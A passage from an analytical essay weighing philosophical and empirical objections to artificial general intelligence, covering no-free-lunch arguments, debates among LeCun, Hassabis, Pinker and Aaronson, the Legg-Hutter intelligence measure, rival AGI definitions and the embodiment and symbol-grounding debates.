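The theorem's importance for AI therefore depends on how much structure the real world has. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, to measure this structure. A million zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the program would have to contain the whole list. Most possible data resemble the coin tosses, since at most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. An average over all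 possible problems is therefore mostly an average over noise, from which no method could learn anything. Real datasets are much more orderly, and Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels in most of the datasets they tried far below the size that random labels would need.

They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in tasks they weren't designed for. In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and gave the pictures to a network built for recognising images. Such networks are designed for pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related. These pictures weren't like that, but the network still predicted the labels well. In another experiment they measured the probability that GPT-3, an early LLM, assigned to number sequences generated by simple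 formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complicated. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, produced simple sequences more often than complicated ones.

Goldblum and colleagues calculated that a program could choose the right learning method for each problem, although people sometimes take the no free lunch theorem to mean that an expert must do it. If the program tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and chose the best, that model's error rate on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those 20,000.

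Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no free lunch theorems should play no part in arguments about how far engineers must tailor a learner to its task. The three-point example suggests they are right, but their experiments have limits. A network that predicts flight delays well may still do worse than one designed for tabular data. Researchers also tend to keep datasets that contain a pattern worth finding, so benchmarks probably make the world look more orderly than it is. And although a structured world makes broad learners possible, it doesn't guarantee that anyone has built one. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the standard design for LLMs, use a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms.

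### Are humans specialised?

On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun said that people think of themselves as general but that this is an illusion, and he gave chess as an example. Choosing a good move means exploring a branching tree of possible moves, and he said people do this badly because they cannot hold enough of the tree in memory, as The Decoder reported. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops the argument. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best player ever, is superb at chess only by human standards and plays poorly compared with a program that is no longer hard to write. It also argues that people who admire human generality define "general" by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general.

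Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical lesson of the no free lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the problems it is likely to meet. But he argued that brains are general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

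The Turing machine argument is weak. A program that tried every possible rule until one fitted the data would also eventually learn anything computable, and nobody would call it intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That is true, but most of the problems outside the sliver are not worth solving. A grid of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, and the number of ways to sort those pictures into two piles is 2 raised to that power. Nearly all of these sortings follow no rule. No person or computer could learn one from examples, for the same reason that a searcher among all eight functions learns nothing from a 0. Counting these sortings as human blind spots makes people look narrow,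 but only by a standard that no possible mind could meet.

Chess is a better example because it is highly structured and people are still bad at it. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which bats do much better than people. But people noticed both weaknesses and built chess programs and sonar to make up for them. Programmers who would easily lose to Magnus Carlsen have written software that beats him, which fits Byrnes's argument that a general intelligence can build what it lacks. LeCun could answer that the worst blind spots are the ones nobody has noticed. He may be right, since a dog can't do calculus and doesn't know that calculus exists. But nobody can give an example of a human blind spot like this, because somebody would have to notice it first.

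In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes is willing to describe humans as adapted to a niche, but says that niche includes every continent and the moon. He uses "general" to mean only "not specific", so calling humans specialised does not answer his argument.

LeCun's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence depends on "general" meaning "universal". His other points hold without that definition. Human abilities are uneven, and evolution strongly influenced which ones are weak. Human performance is not a natural upper limit, and an AI that merely copied people would also copy their weaknesses at chess and statistics. Byrnes could accept all of these points without changing his claims about AGI.

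Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. It wouldn't need to have all these skills at once. This is a strange proposal from people who reject general intelligence, because an SAI would easily count as an AGI in Byrnes's sense. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that their definition closely resembles one by the AI researcher François Chollet, except that he calls the ability general and they refuse to. They expect to be accused of quibbling over words, and reply that words matter when a whole field is choosing its goal. They think the belief that humans are general has led researchers to aim at imitating humans, which they consider too modest.

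Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they reject seven definitions on these grounds. They reject four of the seven as inconsistent, mostly for calling something general when it covers only human abilities or only valuable work. That is a fault only if "general" has to mean "universal", which is the point in dispute. Their own definition is hard to assess. They propose to measure SAI by how fast a system learns new tasks, but a system might learn Portuguese in an hour and never learn plumbing, so somebody would have to decide how much each task counts. They say that only useful tasks count, but they don't define "useful".

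Goldfeder and colleagues' practical argument for specialisation is sounder. A system with fixed memory and computing power will usually predict protein structures better if it doesn't also have to learn to fold laundry. Training on several tasks at once helps when the tasks have something in common, but can hurt performance when they compete for the same capacity. This matters to engineers deciding how to allocate limited resources. But Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one system can contain specialised parts and send each task to the right one, and Byrnes would call such a system an AGI if it could build new parts when it needed them.

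### Pinker's horsepower

Pinker set out his objection in an essay included in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog (Aaronson 2022). He finds most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained, and the mystical versions imagine a power to solve any problem. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, the same basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose. He infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and expects AI to bring "better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose superintelligence.

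In the same essay, Pinker compares horsepower to the g factor, the statistic that psychologists extract from people's scores on different mental tests. He thinks the g factor is real and useful for comparing people. But he says it isn't a mechanism, any more than horsepower is the mechanism that makes a car move.

The comparison works well against anyone who explains the moon landing only by saying that people were intelligent, but it does not show that "general intelligence" is meaningless. A driver can sensibly expect a 400-horsepower car to pull a caravan up a hill faster than a 40-horsepower one without knowing what a piston does. Byrnes also proposes a mechanism, a learning algorithm that runs throughout the cortex. Pinker would probably say that Byrnes is wrong about the cortex, but he could only say so if the theory were meaningful.

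Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and offered an example instead: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the AI could also emulate sped-up versions of von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, Aaronson thinks almost anyone would call it superintelligent. If brains work by computation, nothing in principle rules out such a system.

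Pinker answered that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a machine that gave the same advice in seconds would be no wiser. Pinker also argued that speed helps little in a search through possible theories, because the number of theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speedup barely extends the search. Aaronson objected that Pinker had changed the example, since his imaginary AI already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he added the speed. Aaronson is right. His example shows that "far more capable than any human scientist" can describe something definite, but not that there is one ingredient called intelligence that Einstein had a lot of, which is the idea Pinker was attacking.

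In a second round later that year, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's superpowers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and would recognise Superman, but no single physiology produces all of these, and engineers built aeroplanes and X-ray machines separately. He said this was what he meant by "incoherent". Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replied that Pinker had changed his claim. A perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics forbids, and if superintelligence is like that, Pinker needs an argument from physics or biology. Aaronson doubted there was one, because evolution had to fit the human brain through the birth canal and run it on very little energy, and never selected it for number theory.

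Aaronson then imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about the computer. The sceptic asks why anyone would expect one device to play music, order food, keep a calendar and do difficult sums, as if a single "superpower" lay behind them all. A single principle did turn out to lie behind them, because one machine can run any program. This is a very good reply to the claim that unrelated abilities cannot have a common source. Pinker could still point out that the computer is partly a collection of gadgets, since people had to write the music player and the calendar separately, but believers in AGI expect a machine that writes the programs too.

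### A formula for universal intelligence

Pinker complained that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. Legg and Hutter had tried fifteen years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and their definition is very close to Pinker's own. The difference is that they ask for success in a "wide range" of environments, which requires some way of adding up the results. With its weights filled in, their sum is:

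$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent $\pi$ chooses actions, and the environment $\mu$ responds to each one with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, the agent is a player who guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins by guessing right. The environment is the coin-tossing system. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate.

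$V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, and one that always guesses two heads is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count and changes its guess will eventually do better than both. Because the formula adds up results from so many environments, it favours agents that learn.

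The weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, makes simple environments count for more. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit program. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Some such preference is necessary, because treating all possible environments alike would bring back the eight functions, where every strategy ties. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Programs can only approximate the score, and Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation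 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a usable test.

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. Mathematicians usually ignore this, because switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of language cannot be ignored for intelligence scores. They describe it as the choice of a reference machine.

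Leike and Hutter's method starts with any agent that always opens with the same move. They construct an environment that gives zero reward forever after that move and full reward forever after any other opening. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9 per cent of the total weight. The agent now scores below 0.001, and every agent that opens differently scores above 0.999. They applied this method to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal, which gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

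These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a natural one to use instead. One researcher tried to settle the choice by averaging over how easily each machine could simulate the others, and proved that this method gives no stable answer. Requiring the chosen machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

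The result counts against ranking every possible mind on one neutral scale. It does less damage to the modest idea of a broad ability to figure things out. An economist could make Zurich look cheaper than Cairo by choosing the right basket of goods, but people can still call Zurich expensive because they have in mind the things people usually buy. Likewise, someone who calls humans more generally intelligent than bees has in mind a range of problems that people find worth solving. LeCun would be right to point out that humans have then chosen a test on which humans do well, and the remedy is to say which problems count.

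### Too many definitions

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, sets a formal requirement for calling a system an AGI. On his account, the claim is neither true nor false until someone has stated the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. He also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. Most words for abilities are relative in this way. A good driver in Nebraska may be a dangerous one in Naples, and people handle this by naming the place when it matters.

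Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper compared this claim with rival definitions of AGI, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. A definition based on performance supported the claim, but definitions based on levels of capability, the psychology of human abilities and the speed of learning new skills did not. An economic definition could not be applied without data on how many workers the systems had replaced. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and newer systems might change some of the verdicts. But the definitions measure different quantities, so they may still lead to different verdicts even with better evidence about the systems.

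Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term "AGI" is too vague to guide a field. Because people use the same term, they assume they share a goal when they don't. "Generality" can mean, among other things, doing many tasks, being able to learn any task, coping with unfamiliar data or accepting many kinds of input, and papers that depend on the word often don't define it. This vagueness lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for. It also makes the system hard to test, since engineers can't specify normal operating conditions for something that is supposed to work everywhere.

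Defining AGI by profit adds to the confusion. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, under its agreement with Microsoft AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A company might earn that much from a narrow product in wide demand, or lose money on a machine that can do almost any job.

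Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from other disciplines and from the people whom AI affects. They concede that some attempts at a better definition of AGI avoid some of the problems, but they think AGI is attractive because it offers the whole field a single goal, which they consider a mistake. They also think the term is now so associated with hype that no definition could remove the association.

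None of this makes general intelligence incoherent, though it may be good advice about how to run a field. Something can be a poor research goal and still happen. Byrnes thinks people need a word for machines that could do every part of his job, so that they can discuss the consequences, and he doesn't much mind which word they use. He sees no sharp line between such machines and today's narrower ones, but he thinks some possible machines would definitely be AGIs, just as some men are definitely bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

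That reply deals with vagueness better than it deals with rival definitions. People who disagree about whether someone is bald at least agree that hair is what matters, whereas one company defines AGI by skills and another by dollars. Anyone who states a definition and sticks to it, as Byrnes mostly does, can avoid that confusion. The boundary would still be vague, which is harmless for most purposes but a serious problem for a contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives, because the people who sign or enforce it need to know the date it arrives.

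## The objection that intelligence needs a body

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether a computer could meet it. Some critics think it couldn't, because a computer has no body. They defend at least four theses, each stronger than the one before. The learning thesis is that a body helps a mind to learn. The grounding thesis is that concepts get their content from sensing and acting, so a system that has only processed text doesn't know what its words mean. The activity thesis is that thinking partly consists of things the body does. The organism thesis is that only a living thing that continually makes and maintains itself can be intelligent.

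Only the organism thesis rules out intelligent machines altogether. An engineer who accepted the other three could respond by building a robot.

### Learning with a body

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether young animals have to move themselves to learn to use their eyes. They put ten pairs of kittens that had spent most of their lives in the dark in a lit carousel, one pair at a time. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other round in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walker saw the scene change because of its own movements. Afterwards the walkers stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff" (a sheet of glass over a drop) and blinked at approaching objects. The passengers failed these tests, but recovered within days once they could walk about in the light.

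Defenders of embodiment often cite the experiment, but it supports less than they sometimes suggest. Both kittens had bodies, and the difference between them was that the passenger could not control what it saw. A program that steers a camera or a video game character has that control. Held and Hein also tested only how well the kittens used vision to guide their movements, not whether the passengers had become worse at solving problems.

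The best evidence that lacking a body handicaps machines is how much text they need. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the equivalent of GPT-3's training text. A child learns to talk in a few years from a tiny fraction of that. Xu and colleagues suggest that children need less language because interacting with the world teaches them things they can transfer from one subject to another. But LLMs differ from children in other ways too, and Byrnes would attribute the gap to the learning algorithm. Even if he is wrong, a believer in AGI can easily accept the learning thesis, because a machine that learns slowly can still reach general intelligence, especially if it reads as fast as a computer does.

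### Where concepts get their content

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols become connected to the things they stand for. He gave the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in other Chinese words. They could look up words forever without learning what any of them meant. Harnad answered that people connect some words to the world through their senses and movements, then use those words to define others. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a short description.

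Harnad applies this to LLMs in *Language writ large* (2025), written as a dialogue with ChatGPT. He says that LLMs completely lack sensorimotor grounding and asks how they manage so well without it. Part of his answer is that human language, at a large enough scale, has constraints of its own that can make a model's output coherent. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that LLMs have no grounding of their own but can exploit that of the people who wrote the training text, which records much of what those people learned by using their eyes and hands. If that is right, anyone who uses the grounding thesis against machines has to explain what a machine would gain from grounding of its own.

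Studying people blind from birth is a useful test, since they can learn about colour only indirectly. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 such people, and two groups of sighted people, to sort and compare animals by appearance. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, and disagreed most about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

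In a 2021 follow-up, Kim, Bedny and others found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. For example, both groups thought that two bananas were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. So people can understand a good deal about colour without ever having seen it. But the participants could still hear, touch, smell, taste and move around, so the studies show only that a person can do without one sense, not all of them.

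LLMs allow a harsher test. Xu and colleagues compared four models of the 2023 generation with several thousand people who had rated words for earlier studies. Some ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, had no direct link to any one sense. Others covered six senses (the usual five, plus awareness of the inside of the body) and movements of five parts of the body. A typical question was how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers changed "you" in the question to "human beings".

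They then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less closely than two people agree with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that it did.

| Type of feature | Comparisons (features × models) | No evidence of a shortfall | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 | 2 |

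Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone recovers the non-sensory side of human concepts but captures the sensory and motor side poorly. The last column complicates that conclusion. GPT-4 accounts for every success in the bottom two rows. On touch and vision, it agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other. Most of its shortfalls on movement were small, and it clearly failed only on hearing.

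GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and its lead over the text-only GPT-3.5 was largest for features connected with sight. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's ratings of how visual a word is had a correlation of 0.27 with human ratings, while GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.76. The gap suggests that grounding a model in one of the senses helps a great deal, but image training may not explain all of it. Google's Gemini was also trained on images, yet it fell short on every sense and every kind of movement, and the companies have published little about how their models differ.

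Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gap depends partly on how researchers ask. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) used ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to work out which words it treated as similar in sensory and motor terms, and did the same for people. The two patterns had a correlation of only 0.19. After extra training on human ratings of about 2,400 English words, the correlation rose to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the model's results for movement.

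A sceptic can rightly point out that the ratings came from people with bodies, but ratings for a few thousand words can hardly contain a lifetime of seeing and touching. Much of the structure was probably already in the model, and the training taught it to produce that structure on request. Training in a question-and-answer format barely improved the model's ratings, which also suggests that part of the gain came from learning how to do the rating task.

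Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a gap between what people and LLMs associate with abstract words, and larger models haven't closed it. They asked 21 LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the properties or situations they associated with each word, as people had done in earlier experiments. People often mention feelings, but the models mentioned them less and gave more related words. When the researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared the patterns word by word, no model correlated with people above 0.37, while two groups of people correlated with each other above 0.9. The models did better when they rated 751 nouns directly on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion or sound. The best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89.

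Chlapanis and colleagues infer that the models have the information but do not use it as people do when they answer freely. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human figure comes from averages over whole groups, and a single person would probably also score well below 0.9. Still, the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so they do differ from people in some shared way.

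All these studies measure how closely a model resembles a person, and a brilliant alien would probably do badly on them too. General intelligence doesn't require associating justice with the same feelings people do. The grounding thesis would be an objection to machine intelligence only if lacking sensations left machines unable to understand problems.

In "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?" (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. Its mental life would be restricted, since many ordinary thoughts depend on the senses. He concludes that LLMs' lack of senses does not prove that they don't think or understand, though he does not claim that they do.

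A mathematician who lost every sense overnight could presumably still finish a proof the next morning. If someone built an exact copy of her brain, the copy would never have sensed anything, but it's hard to see why it couldn't finish the proof too. A defender of grounding can reply that the copy inherits the results of her experience, much as an LLM inherits the results of the experience of the people who wrote its training text. That seems right, but it implies that a thinker can get its grounding second-hand.

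### Thinking by doing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for something like the activity thesis in a well-known paper, "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). Robots of the time typically built an internal model of a room and planned a route through it before moving. Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots with no central model. Three layers of control ran at the same time. The lowest steered the robot away from obstacles, the second made it wander and the third sent it towards distant places. One of the group's robots roamed the offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Brooks concluded that a robot does better to use the world itself as its model, since it can always look again.

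Brooks also argued from evolutionary history. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and only a few hundred million more to produce people. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order, and programs without bodies have helped prove famous theorems. Brooks could answer that these programs learned from text written by people, who were themselves products of those three billion years of evolution.

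Counting on one's fingers is an everyday example of thinking by doing. In 1994 David Kirsh and Paul Maglio reported that players of the video game Tetris often rotate a falling piece to see whether it will fit, because rotating it on the screen is quicker than rotating it in imagination. Pressing the button is part of how the player works out where the piece goes. But the piece exists only on a screen, and a program could rotate it too, so the example doesn't show that intelligence needs a body.

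A more specific claim, from motor simulation theories, is that someone who sees a hand reach for a cup understands the movement by unconsciously imitating it in their own motor system. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this with people born without arms or with severely shortened ones, who cannot imitate an arm movement even covertly. These participants perceived, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people did. Few people are born this way, so the samples in such research are small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must be able to make an arm movement to understand it.

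A later experiment found a more limited role for simulation. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza 2023), people born without arms watched animations that showed a moving person as points of light. They recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions, but only when the researchers degraded the animations. Simulating a movement therefore seems to help when the view is poor.

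A defender of embodiment can still say that people without arms simulate a reach with some other part of the body. Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020) give that reply some support in *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*. They found that parts of the brain involved in action are organised by what an action achieves, whichever body part carries it out. As further evidence for embodiment, Xu and colleagues mention that damage to the motor cortex makes it harder to process action words. People don't need arms to understand reaching, but the experiments leave open whether they need a body of some kind.

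### Only living things

Johannes Jaeger, a researcher at the University of Vienna who works between biology and philosophy, thinks a robot body would not give an AI general intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) defines general intelligence to include the ability to set and adjust one's own goals. He argues that organisms can do this because they make themselves. A cell builds its own membrane and enzymes, which in turn keep the cell going, a process biologists call autopoiesis. It gives every organism, even a bacterium, a first goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive. An algorithm gets its goals from the people who write it or choose its training data, so it always acts on someone else's behalf. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory.

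Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, similarly defines embodiment as a precarious dependence on an environment. A drought matters to a plant because it can kill the plant, whereas nothing matters to a pocket calculator. Bruiger says that no simulated body or physical robot has had such embodiment so far. He can imagine a robot that repairs itself, but its parts would not maintain themselves as cells do. He is less categorical than Jaeger and allows that engineers might one day recreate embodiment. He expects trouble if they do, because a machine whose survival was at stake would have a will of its own.

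These arguments explain why a machine might not care about anything, but it is less clear why it would have to care in order to figure things out. By Jaeger's definition, a system that could cure any disease, but only when someone asked it to, would not have general intelligence. He can define the term that way, but the definition would not matter much to people who hope for such a system or fear it.

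The contrast between inner and outer goals is also less sharp than it looks. If Byrnes is right about the steering subsystem, evolution supplied the drives behind people's goals, much as programmers would supply an AGI's reward function. Jaeger could reply that programmers have purposes and evolution has none. That difference matters to whether the machine is somebody's tool, but it has no obvious effect on how well the machine can plan.

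Jaeger also argues that algorithms operate in a "small world" where everything has a precise definition, while organisms have to cope with ambiguity and decide for themselves what is relevant. A purely formal system, he says, has no room for a double entendre. Yet LLMs can explain double entendres and invent new ones. Jaeger calls this mimicry, and he readily accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks. But the more this mimicry can do, the more his thesis becomes a claim about terminology.

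Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from physics in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that an organism is a complex system in the technical sense. It takes in energy from outside, its behaviour is chaotic and depends on context, and the range of states it can be in keeps changing. They say that no one can predict such systems mathematically, and that engineers can build only what they can predict. This would rule out an artificial parrot that could handle a new situation correctly the first time it met one while foraging, let alone an artificial person. Landgrebe and Smith think people can apply their intelligence to any subject, which is close to the opposite of LeCun's view.

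The computer scientist William Rapaport, who like Smith works at the University at Buffalo, raises two main objections in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). The first is that Landgrebe and Smith keep referring to "existing" or "known" mathematics, but something mathematicians can't do today may still be possible. The second is that AGI does not need a perfect model of the brain. A self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer accidents than human drivers. Since people's abilities vary, a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range, and it could do so by different methods than people use. Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never asked for perfection. They claim that nobody can model a complex system well enough at any level of precision.

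Rapaport's objections are reasonable, but there is a simpler one. Developers already build LLMs whose behaviour they can't predict, and they have to test each one to find out what it can do. This makes Landgrebe and Smith's premise about engineering look false, even if an LLM is, as they believe, only an equation with billions of parameters. It may still be true that no equation can do what a parrot does, but they would need another argument to show it.

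### "We can give the AGI a virtual body"

In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes places himself somewhere in the middle of the embodiment debate. He agrees that an AGI will need to be able to take some actions, such as calling up a particular book and turning to a particular passage, but he doubts that it needs a whole body. His example is Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an Irish writer who had lifelong quadriplegia. Nolan couldn't speak, and typed with a pointer strapped to his forehead while his mother steadied his head. His autobiographical *Under the Eye of the Clock* won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for 1987.

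Nolan learned English from an ordinary childhood's worth of speech, without the 20,000 years of reading, so whatever makes children such efficient learners can't depend on walking or grasping. But we can learn little from his case about the role of sensing, because he could see, hear and feel his own body, and his family talked to him constantly. He could also affect what happened around him by communicating with his eyes and head, which fits Byrnes's view that a mind needs some actions but not many. No human case could settle the grounding thesis, because a person who had never had any senses could not have learned a language in which to tell anyone about it.

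Byrnes also argues that engineers could supply any part of embodiment that turned out to matter. They could give an AGI a robot body or a virtual body in a simulated world, and they could program virtual hormones if hormones proved necessary.

This is a convincing answer to the learning thesis. In 2018 OpenAI trained a program to turn a block in a simulated robot hand, and the program then did it with a physical hand. Soft, messy or living materials are harder to simulate than a block. A learner that practised on a bad simulation would pick up its errors, but practice with a real robot could correct them.

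The answer also works against the grounding thesis, though a robot body works better here than a virtual one. A critic might say that a virtual apple teaches a machine only about virtual apples, but that objection does not apply to a machine that picks up real ones. Harnad's theory requires words to be connected to things through sensing and acting, but it does not require a biological body. The activity thesis is not much of a problem for this answer either, since Brooks built robots and the Tetris players did their thinking in a virtual world.

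Defenders of the organism thesis, by contrast, deny that simulating a living thing is enough. The philosopher John Searle made the underlying point in 1980, when he observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Jaeger says that installing an algorithm in robotic hardware would not make it an agent. In his view, Byrnes's offer of virtual hormones does not answer the objection, because they would regulate only a virtual metabolism, and nothing would die if that metabolism stopped.

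Whether this matters depends on whether intelligence is more like rain or more like arithmetic. Simulated rain isn't wet, but a simulated calculator gives real sums. If an AGI with a virtual body worked out how to build a better solar cell, a factory could make the cell and it would produce real electricity. So general intelligence, in the sense of figuring things out, is more like arithmetic. Having something at stake, and perhaps feeling anything, may be more like rain. Jaeger and Bruiger could be right about stakes and feeling and still be wrong about what machines will be able to do.

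### Observations that would separate the theses

The learning thesis is the easiest to test. Researchers could repeat the kitten experiment with machines by giving three copies of one learning algorithm the same text. One copy would also control a real or simulated body, a second would also receive a recording of everything the first sensed, and the third would get only the text. If the copy with the body then learned algebra or law from fewer examples than the other two, the body would have helped with more than movement. If the copy with the recording did just as well, the benefit would have come from the extra data rather than from control.

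Ellie Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) describes research that compares models trained only on text with models that have some grounding. If researchers can find no measurable difference, there is little reason to say that grounding matters here. The comparison should include both ratings and practical problems, such as whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase. If text-only models kept failing at such problems however large they grew, and grounded models did not, the grounding thesis would look much stronger. However, current models that accept images still make elementary errors in visual perception, and a badly designed vision system could hide the benefit of vision.

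People who lose the use of their bodies as adults can provide evidence on the activity thesis. A stroke at 43 left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, and he dictated a book by blinking his left eyelid as an assistant recited the alphabet. He had already spent four decades learning through his body, so his case doesn't test the learning or grounding theses. But if bodily movement were a large part of thinking, he should have lost much of his ability to think, and the book suggests that he didn't.

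The organism thesis is harder to test. Jaeger's one testable prediction is that algorithms will never surpass people in general intelligence. Suppose a machine with no metabolism ran Byrnes's billion-dollar company for ten years, deciding for itself which products to drop and which of the founders' instructions no longer made sense. Jaeger could say that it was still acting on behalf of whoever switched it on. If he would say so no matter what the machine did, his thesis makes no prediction about what machines can do, and people who want to know how capable machines will become can set it aside.

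## The objection that invention is trial and error

Kevin Kelly sees nothing in nature that would stop people from building a machine smarter than they are, but he doesn't expect much to happen the day after one is built. In *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium, he coined "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argued that thinking may be only a small part of science, and that the rest is experiments.

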